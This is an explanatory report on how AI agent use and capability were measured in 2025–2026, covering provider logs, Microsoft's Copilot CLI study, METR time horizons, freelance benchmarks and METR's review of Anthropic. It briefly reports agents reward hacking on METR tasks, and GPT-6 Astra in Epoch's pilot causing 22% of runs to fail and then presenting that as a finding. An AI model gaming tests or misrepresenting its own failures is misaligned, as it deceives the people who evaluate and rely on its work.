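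People in the study who got access in July made nine times as many agentic queries each as those who got access in October, which the researchers present as typical of early adopters. But the July group had 15 weeks to make those queries, and the October group had three. If everyone started as soon as they could, the July group made less than twice as many queries per person each week.

### Counting tokens instead of people

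OpenRouter passes requests from developers to more than 300 models made by different companies, so it can compare providers in a way that Anthropic and Perplexity cannot. In *State of AI*, Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025) analysed more than 100 trillion tokens of its traffic up to November 2025. They had metadata on each request, such as its length and whether it ended in a tool call, but not its text. The share of tokens from requests that called a tool rose during the year. Programming's share of all tokens grew from about 11% to more than half.

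Agents weigh even more heavily in token counts than in call counts, because the scaffold resends the history at every step, and coding agents weigh the most. The average prompt on OpenRouter was about 6,000 tokens, while prompts about code often exceeded 20,000. If programming prompts averaged 20,000, half of all tokens would come from 15% of requests. Aubakirova and colleagues conclude that the median request is now part of an "agent-like loop", but token shares and averages do not show what the median request is like.

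The programming figure has other weaknesses. OpenRouter classifies about 0.25% of requests by topic, using at most the first 1,000 characters of each prompt. In an agent's request, these often come from the scaffold's standing instructions, so OpenRouter may well count a coding agent's work on a press release as programming. The labels have also been consistent only since May 2025, which makes the 11% starting point doubtful.

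Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift to Agentic AI*, put users and tokens side by side for OpenAI's products. They took everyone who had used ChatGPT or Codex in the four weeks to 11 June 2026:

| Type of account | Users who used Codex | Codex's share of output tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Individual | Under 1% | 16.5% |
| Organisational | 17.3% | 63.3% |
| OpenAI's own staff | Almost all | 99.8% |

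So few organisational users used agents, but agents already produced most of the output. Averaging each user's share can also hide how much agents produce. The average engineer with an organisational account generated 26.8% of their tokens in Codex, but Codex accounted for 88.3% of all such engineers' tokens combined. This happens when a few people use a product very heavily. For example, if nine engineers generate 1,000 tokens each in ChatGPT and a tenth generates 81,000 in Codex, the average engineer's Codex share is 10% and the group's is 90%.

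In the table, Codex represents agents and ChatGPT represents chatbots, which Johnston and colleagues admit is a simplification. In one week in June, 60.3% of Codex turns and 21.9% of ChatGPT turns used a tool. By Anthropic's definition, a good deal of agent use therefore takes place in ChatGPT, and a large part of Codex use is conversation.

The study also reports that users are delegating bigger jobs. In December 2025, 2.1% of individual Codex users sent at least one request that a model estimated would take an experienced person eight hours or more. By May 2026, the share was 25.6%. This share can also rise if people send more requests of the same size. For example, if 0.5% of requests are that large, about 2.5% of people who send five requests a month will send at least one large request, compared with 26% of people who send 60. Requests probably did get larger, but more frequent use could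 explain part of the increase.

### Microsoft's list of everyone who could have used an agent

Unlike these companies, an employer knows a good deal about the people who did not use a product. Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026), in *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, studied tens of thousands of engineers at Microsoft between 5 January and 29 April 2026. They had a list of the engineers who were free to use Copilot CLI, a coding agent from Microsoft's subsidiary GitHub, and a log of those who did, whereas studies of public code miss agents that leave no trace. They left out engineers who also had access to Claude Code, since those engineers faced a different choice.

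Engineers counted as having tried Copilot CLI if they opened it once. To count as having kept it, they had to use it on at least five of the 14 days beginning with their first use, or roughly every other working day.

Colleagues' use of the tool had the strongest association with an engineer's first try. If more than a quarter of the engineers who shared the same manager's manager had used it in the past two weeks, an engineer's odds of trying it that week were 216% higher than if none had. For an engineer with a 2% chance in a group with no users, that corresponds to a chance of about 6% in the higher-use group. The odds of keeping it were 66% higher on the same comparison. Engineers may have copied one another, or similar people may work together, and the study cannot separate these explanations.

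Engineers who already used Copilot in their code editors had 49–83% higher odds of trying Copilot CLI than those who did not, but 12–15% lower odds of continuing to use it. The researchers suggest that these engineers were less likely to keep using it because they had a familiar tool to go back to. A count of first uses alone would have made them look like the most enthusiastic group. Even Microsoft's complete list measures adoption of Copilot CLI rather than of agents in general, because the editor version also includes an agent mode, and an engineer who never opened Copilot CLI might still have used an agent every day.

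To estimate the effect on output, the researchers used data from engineers who used neither Copilot CLI nor Claude Code to predict how many pull requests colleagues who used either tool in the first week would have merged without it. Those early users merged 24% more than predicted, with a 95% interval from 14.5% to 33.7%. The researchers found no effect when they repeated the calculation with a false start date in October, which supports the estimate. However, the early users chose to use the tools, and merged pull requests range from trivial to large.

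A comparison of each engineer's own weeks gave a larger figure. Engineers merged 50% more pull requests in weeks with five or more days of agent use than in weeks with none. This is weaker evidence that agents caused the difference, because an engineer who spends a week on holiday or in meetings will use the tool less and merge less, regardless of the tool's effect.

### Runs that nobody starts by hand

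Employers mostly track AI with measures designed for software that people operate themselves. Young (2026), in *Adoption Telemetry*, notes that Microsoft's dashboard counts a person as an active Copilot user after one intentional action in 28 days. That hides the difference between occasional and constant use. Young cites data from the monitoring company ActivTrak, in which 82% of AI users kept using it from one quarter to the next but only about 2% had made it a consistent part of their work. (Young proposes a five-stage scale to fix this, but has tested it only on simulated workers.)

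Measuring time instead of clicks helps track chatbot use but fails for agents. ActivTrak also found that 57% of AI users spent under 1% of their working hours in AI tools, which is less than 24 minutes in a 40-hour week. That group would include both someone who spends 20 minutes a week assigning long jobs to agents and someone who occasionally asks a chatbot for a synonym.

The problem gets worse when an agent starts on a timer, as OpenClaw does, or starts other agents. Suppose the online shop's programmer sets an agent to check the error log every half hour and goes on holiday for a week. Each check takes two minutes and three tool calls. Twice that week the agent finds a fault and starts four sub-agents, each of which works for 30 minutes and makes 50 calls. The week's activity is:

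| What the log counts | Total |
|---|---|
| Prompts that a person typed | 0 |
| Active users | 0 or 1 |
| Scheduled runs | 336 |
| Runs, including sub-agents | 344 |
| Tool calls | 1,408 |
| Hours of agent work | 15.2 |

The number of active users depends on whether scheduled runs count as activity by the account's owner. The number of runs depends mostly on the timer, and checking every 15 minutes would nearly double it without finding more faults. Hours are a somewhat better measure, but a slow agent takes more of them than a fast one for the same work. The number of faults fixed would be more useful to the shop than any of these, but no provider can get it from its own logs.

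Johnston and colleagues agree that counts of active users, chats and messages may become less informative, so they add up how long agents run instead. OpenAI employees at the 99th percentile had agents working for about 71 hours a day, equivalent to about three agents running nonstop. The median employee had 2.5 hours. At some point in one week, 28.6% of the staff had five or more agents running at once. The totals include pauses of up to 30 minutes, so a 25-minute wait for tests to finish counts as working time.

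Those 71 hours exclude runs started by a batch script. Anthropic's June study also covers only interactive sessions, and Anthropic says the use it leaves out is "a substantial share of activity". The best published data on how independently agents work therefore omit the runs with the least human involvement. The omission is understandable, because without a person's prompts it is hard to tell where one piece of work ends and the next begins. But if a company moved most of its agent work to overnight schedules, these measures would show a decline.

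### Agents that the employer does not know about

Microsoft's logs cover the agents that Microsoft approved. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) examines unapproved agents. It cites a 2025 survey in which 44% of employees admitted using AI in ways that broke their employer's rules, and 61% had avoided revealing their use. The survey covers AI in general, but agents are harder to find than chatbots because an inventory of installed software will miss an agent that consists of a few dozen lines of code. Network monitoring can show an encrypted connection but not which program opened it, and it shows nothing if the model runs on the laptop.

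Canale and Soulis built a detector for Windows computers and tried it on 12 artificial agents. Simple rules about behaviour, such as flagging any program that contacts an outside service and runs commands, also flagged ordinary programs. Their detector avoided this by checking whether the service was an AI provider, but it caught an intermittently running agent in only about one scan in three. Eight hourly scans would catch such an agent 96% of the time if each scan were an independent chance, but scans on the hour could always miss an agent that runs for two minutes at half past.

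Unapproved use also distorts the providers' figures. An engineer who does company work through a personal Codex subscription appears in OpenAI's data as an individual user, which makes organisations look slower to adopt agents than they are. If an agent reaches Claude through OpenRouter, Anthropic may see only OpenRouter as the customer. Removing an agent may not end its activity, because other agents may keep using scripts or MCP servers it left behind.

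### Companies that measure their own products

Every provider in these studies sells the product it measured. OpenAI employees wrote the Codex paper with two academics whom the company paid as contractors, and OpenAI staff reviewed it. The paper reports that weekly users grew more than fivefold in five months, which could describe a small product or a huge one. Yang and colleagues removed the numbers from the axis of their growth chart. Anthropic used Claude to judge how risky Claude's actions were and whether its sessions succeeded, and privacy rules kept the researchers from reading the sessions to check its judgments.

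In a Microsoft paper, Murphy-Hill and colleagues found that engineers merged 24.9% more pull requests in weeks when they used Copilot CLI, and 11.4% more in weeks when they used Claude Code. Microsoft owns the maker of Copilot CLI, and soon after the study period it announced that most engineers would lose their Claude Code licences. The researchers disclose their position and say nobody explicitly pressured them. Microsoft had also given Claude Code to particular divisions, whose work may differ from everyone else's, so the comparison is a poor basis for choosing between the tools.

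As with the consultancies' surveys, the main risk is that companies publish selectively. A provider can pick from dozens of measures, and outsiders cannot compute the ones it leaves out. The companies did publish some results that do little for their marketing, such as Claude Code's 45-second median and the tiny share of individual users who had opened Codex.

Some outside checks are possible because Claude Code can send its activity records to the customer. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* combines such records with GitHub data to study turn lengths and supervision without relying on Anthropic's own logs. Jellyfish sells analytics to software companies, and its dataset is also private. But any employer that collects these records could repeat the measurement on its own staff and include the scheduled runs that Anthropic left out.

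## Measuring how much work agents can do, 2025–2026

A log records how long an agent ran and how many tool calls it made, but not how difficult its work was. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (March 2025), METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests advanced AI models, proposed measuring a task's difficulty by how long a skilled person takes to do it. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which METR predicts that the agent will succeed half the time.

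### How METR calculates a horizon

METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can check each result. METR pays professionals with an average of about five years of relevant experience to do the tasks as fast as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person takes an hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours long. If METR has no reliable human time for a task, a researcher estimates one.

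An agent then attempts each task several times. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, staff choose each model's scaffold, which may be a plain ReAct loop or a product such as Claude Code. A horizon therefore measures the model and scaffold together, as benchmark scores do. Reviewers also look for reward hacking, in which an agent passes the test without doing the work, and correct the scores for it.

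METR then fits a curve to the passes and failures. If $t$ is the length of a task and $h$ is the agent's horizon, the predicted chance of success is

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\log_2 h - \log_2 t)}}$$

The slope $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls with each doubling of task length. The fitting procedure picks the $h$ and $\beta$ that make the observed results most likely. It gives less weight to each task from a large family of similar ones.

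For an agent with a horizon of four hours and a slope of 1, the curve gives:

| Task length for a person | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 1 hour | 88% |
| 2 hours | 73% |
| 4 hours | 50% |
| 8 hours | 27% |
| 16 hours | 12% |

Few companies would accept work that fails half the time, so METR also publishes an 80% horizon. The curve reaches 80% where $\beta(\log_2 h - \log_2 t)$ equals $\ln 4$, or about 1.39, which gives

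$$t_{80} = h \times 2^{-1.39/\beta}$$

In the example, the 80% horizon is about 1.5 hours. If the slope were 0.5 instead, it would be only 35 minutes, though the 50% horizon would still be four hours. METR does not report a 99% horizon because measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short.

The 50% chance is also an average over tasks of that length, and a model may be much more reliable on some than on others. METR gives the example of GPT-5 on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours. It succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest, so running it again would help only with that last group.

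### The trend, and what new tasks did to it

In the March 2025 paper, METR found that the time horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026 it enlarged its set of tasks from 170 to 228. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53 others, often because a description was confusing or an agent could cheat. The number of tasks that take a person at least eight hours rose from 14 to 31.

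The same models then got different horizons. GPT-5 went from 2 hours 18 minutes to 3 hours 34 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.5 from 4 hours 49 minutes to 5 hours 20 minutes. The November 2023 version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6. Since recent models rose and old ones fell, the trend became steeper:

| Models released since | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Growth in a year at the newer rate |
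|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 197 days | 3.6 times |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17 times |

The 2019 row hardly changes, partly because METR reused its earlier estimates for the oldest models instead of retesting them. The trend's start date matters more than the revision. A one-year forecast made in early 2026 would have predicted nearly five times as much growth if the trend started in 2024 rather than 2019. METR also acknowledged that it had no rigid rule for choosing tasks, and that the new ones probably came from a slightly different range of difficulty. Horizons have clearly grown very fast, but it is unclear from METR's data whether they have doubled every three months or every six.

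The enlarged set soon became too easy. To find where an agent's success rate falls to 50%, METR needs tasks that the agent mostly fails, and no task in the set takes a person more than 30 hours. METR had measured how long people took on only five of the 31 longest tasks and had estimated the rest. On 8 May 2026, a month after Lee warned that "the most famous chart in AI might be obsolete soon", METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to the chart, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with these tasks.

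METR tried again in June 2026 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and reported that the result depended heavily on its own judgement calls (METR, 2026). Models have improved a great deal since then. A horizon of several days for a current model would have to be extrapolated beyond the longest task in the set.

### Twelve hours, or five

METR's analysis of Claude Opus 4.6, the model with the longest horizon in March 2026, shows how uncertain these estimates had already become. METR had just corrected a mistake in its curve fitting that had inflated recent horizons by making the slopes too shallow. The corrected figure for Opus 4.6 was 11 hours 59 minutes. METR then tested other reasonable ways to calculate it:

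| Calculation | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Standard method | 11 h 59 min | about 1 h 10 min |
| As if it had passed every task under 15 minutes | about 9 h | over 2 h |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min | about 50 min |
| Adjusted for errors in task lengths | 7 h 38 min | 1 h 16 min |
| Private tasks only, with the same adjustment | 5 h 20 min | 1 h 1 min |

The second row shows a shorter 50% horizon despite better results because the curve has only two adjustable numbers. When a strong agent fails a one-minute task, the curve has to become shallower to give that failure a higher probability. A shallower curve reaches 50% at a longer task length, so failing easy tasks can lengthen the 50% horizon. The 80% horizon nearly doubles when the easy failures are removed, as expected.

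The drop to 7 hours 11 minutes comes almost entirely from a few tasks in RE-Bench, a public set of problems in AI research engineering. Opus 4.6 succeeded at least 86% of the time on four tasks where Opus 4.5 had succeeded 50% of the time or less. Anthropic said it had not trained on these tasks, and METR found no sign in simple checks that the model had memorised them. METR thinks the drop more likely shows that a handful of tasks can change the result by hours.

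Estimates of task length can be far off because people take very different amounts of time to do the same task. METR estimates that 80% of single human attempts take between about a third and three times the task's true length, and that researchers' guesses are even less accurate. The tasks that appear longest therefore probably include several whose length METR overestimated, which inflates the time horizons of models near the top of the range. The adjustment for this is very uncertain, and METR warns against putting much weight on the exact numbers.

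Most of these results stay within METR's confidence intervals, but only because the intervals are so wide. These often run from half the estimate to double it, which for Opus 4.6 would mean about 6 to 24 hours. The January revision gave Opus 4.5 an interval of 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours 9 minutes, narrower than the previous one, which reached 21 hours.

The results for Opus 4.6 also bear on the old argument about compounding errors. If an agent faced the same risk of a fatal mistake in every hour of work, its chance of finishing a task of length $t$ would be $0.5^{t/h}$, where $h$ is its 50% horizon. A 50% horizon of 12 hours would then imply an 80% horizon of 3.9 hours, but the standard method puts the 80% horizon for Opus 4.6 at only about 1 hour 10 minutes. Opus 4.6 therefore failed short tasks more often than a constant hourly risk would predict, and failed the longest ones less often.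 One would expect this if some tasks are hard for an agent for reasons largely unrelated to their length.

### Five hours of work and 42 minutes of running

An agent's time horizon is different from how long it can run without help, though people often confuse the two. Anthropic's February 2026 study of Claude Code compared them. METR had estimated a horizon of nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5, while the 99.9th percentile of turn length in Claude Code was about 42 minutes.

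The figures do not conflict, because METR's five hours are the time a person would need for the task. Agents are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete, since they look up less information and often write a program in one go. An agent working seven times as fast as a person would finish a five-hour task in about 43 minutes. Users of Claude Code also give it many small jobs, answer its questions and interrupt it, whereas METR's agents work on one long task without human input.

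The opposite mistake is to treat a long run as a long task. METR counts a task as long only if it can't easily be split into independent pieces, such as fixing a fault in a complex system where each repair exposes another. The online shop's agent that checked an error log every half hour for a week ran 336 two-minute checks, more than 11 hours in all, but METR would count that as a two-minute task done 336 times.

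A horizon is also a poor guide to how long experienced staff would take. METR compares its human times to those of a new employee or a freelancer who has never seen the project, so someone who knows the code would often be much faster. The tasks are also unusually tidy, with clear instructions and automatic marking. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result instead of running tests. So an agent with an eight-hour horizon on METR's tasks could still be unable to do a day's work in most jobs.

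### Paid freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index tests agents on paid projects that freelancers have already completed, including architecture, video editing, product design and data analysis. Human evaluators compare the agent's work with the freelancer's. The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit that helped create the index, defines the automation rate in *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* as the share of projects on which the agent's work is at least as good.

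| Results | System | Automation rate |
|---|---|---|
| Launch, October 2025 | Best agent tested | 2.5% |
| Later update | GPT-5.5 | 6.3% |
| | Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
| | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| Anthropic, November 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra | about 21% each |
| | Claude Fable 5.2, at high effort | 41.3% |

The best score on the index rose from 6 of its 240 projects to 99 in just over a year. Random error on the latest score is about six percentage points either way, far too small to explain the rise. Better models account for only part of it. The Center also gave the models in its update stronger scaffolds than the original agents had, and Anthropic ran Fable 5.2 at a high effort setting, which usually costs more.

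A client still has to find out which 41% of the work is acceptable. Suppose a project would take a freelancer $H$ hours, checking the agent's attempt takes $c$ hours, and a share $a$ of the attempts are good enough. If the freelancer must redo everything else from scratch, the average saving per project is

$$aH - c$$

hours. For a ten-hour project with a one-hour check, an automation rate of 2.5% loses 45 minutes per project, 15.8% saves about 35 minutes, and 41.3% saves just over three hours. Trying an agent was a waste of time for such a client in 2025 and would be well worth it now. In practice the gain would vary between kinds of project, and some rejected work would need only a small repair.

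### Epoch AI tries to automate its own staff

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, tests models on work its own employees do, such as designing graphics, analysing data and planning research. In February 2026, a senior researcher, Anson Ho, tried to hand over his job to AI systems, but they failed every task. Epoch then began running such trials regularly. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) gives the results of the October round. Human graders marked each piece of work against the requirements Epoch would apply to an employee. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could safely leave the task to the model.

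Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with 65%. Hong and colleagues still call that a failed task, because Epoch would have rejected or revised every one of these pieces of work if an employee had submitted it. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set an output limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer, then presented these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. Fable 5.1 produced a chart with too much information in it, despite being given many examples of Epoch's graphic style.

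In the November round, Epoch tested six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that, again, none met the standard for employees on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points behind Fable 5.2, although the two models are roughly level on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single scale.

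Hong and colleagues give several reasons why benchmark scores can differ from performance on real work. Benchmark designers prefer tasks that are easy to mark, they often set the difficulty by what earlier models could do instead of what people can do, and developers may train models for the test. At Epoch, models did better on well-defined jobs such as coding and worse where they had to use judgement or pick up a style from examples. Two models could therefore get the same score on a benchmark index made up mostly of well-defined problems but perform very differently on Epoch's work.

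The pass mark also affects how quickly models appear to improve. If a task had 20 requirements and a model met each one independently 65% of the time, it would meet all 20 about once in 5,000 attempts. At 82%, it would meet them all about 2% of the time, and at 97%, more than half the time. Real requirements are not independent, but the example shows how a model can improve for a long time before it completes any tasks to the required standard, then complete many within a short period.

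Epoch has already removed basic chart-making from the trial because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch's staff now partly automate that step. Removing it makes sense for a test of what remains difficult, but the average score then leaves out some of the progress and is lower than it would be with a fixed list of tasks.

Epoch is one small organisation, and tests of other kinds of work rank the same models differently. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first across 206 tasks in 11 fields, including chip design, law and quantitative trading, although they judged it poor at software engineering. They chose fields where they expect the strongest models to be most valuable and excluded others, such as government and real estate. An employer deciding between Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra would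 learn more from testing both on a dozen of its own tasks than from either ranking.

### When developers were slower with AI

None of these tests measures how much faster people work when they have an agent. METR studied this in a randomised trial in early 2025. Sixteen experienced open-source developers worked on 246 tasks in projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task. They took 19% longer when AI was allowed. Beforehand, they expected AI to save them 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved 20%.

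At the time, METR estimated a horizon of about an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the models these developers used. A one-hour horizon and a 19% slowdown are compatible because the horizon compares an agent with a newcomer to the project, while the trial compared experts with and without AI help. The experts already knew the project well, and they had to check the AI's suggestions against the standards of a mature project.

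The result is now dated because the tools have changed so much. When METR tried to repeat the experiment with newer tools, many developers did not want to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and others held back tasks they would have hated to do by hand. In February 2026, METR explained that this had made its new data unreliable and that it was changing the design. It also thought developers were probably getting a larger speed-up from AI than a year earlier. METR (2026) included the new data in its progress report for that month.

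A trial can miss much of AI's benefit if developers withhold tasks where AI helps. Suppose AI saves 40% of the time on half of a developer's tasks and nothing on the other half, and every task takes equally long without AI. The true average saving is 20%. If the developer withholds half of the tasks where AI helps, the trial will measure a saving of only about 13%.

Surveys avoid this problem but rely on people's own estimates, which in 2025 got even the direction of the effect wrong. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how much more value they created with AI, as well as how much faster they worked. A researcher might use an agent to build an interactive dashboard in an hour that would have taken two days by hand. The gain in speed is large, but the gain in value may be slight if nobody would have spent two days on the dashboard.

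The amount of code written is also hard to interpret as a measure of work. Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argues that this does not mean they did eight times as much research, since coding is only part of the job, but that coding agents alone have probably more than doubled a researcher's effective output. Kwa assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it was before 2025. If agents write twice as many lines for the same job, an eightfold rise in code is only a fourfold rise in work done. Some of Kwa's colleagues at METR disagree with the assumptions and the conclusion.

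### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR examined how AI was affecting research at Anthropic and published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's team, equivalent to two and a half full-time staff, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens for the work.

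METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) shortened this to Anthropic "developing its artificial intelligence systems around twice as quickly", which could also mean that the company was releasing twice as many models or finishing each one in half the time, neither of which METR had measured.

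For the public part of its case, METR relied on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores on it had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers lowered the figure to 1.4. To explain that gap, METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier progress may have looked slower than it was, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are.

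The result also depends on whether unreleased models are counted. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump, at Claude Mythos, and otherwise no change in pace. That reading is much harder to defend when internal models are included, but outsiders cannot test those models.

METR attributed perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI but called this judgement substantially uncertain. If Anthropic's pace has doubled, that estimate implies it would still be moving 1.2 times as fast as before without AI. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change. Other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. Most of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so the pace could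 be quite different for the kind of work that Epoch's models failed.

The estimate mattered to Anthropic's safety policy, which sets an early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic's public risk report in August put the speed-up from AI at less than double. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that a private version of the report stated this less confidently, and that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of its indicators. METR's own intervals are too wide to distinguish 1.97 from 2. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

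Readers cannot check most of this, because Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information and redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year, but according to Mowshowitz, Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that finding. Even the full evidence might not have resolved the uncertainty, because METR says that much of what it saw had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to weigh it.
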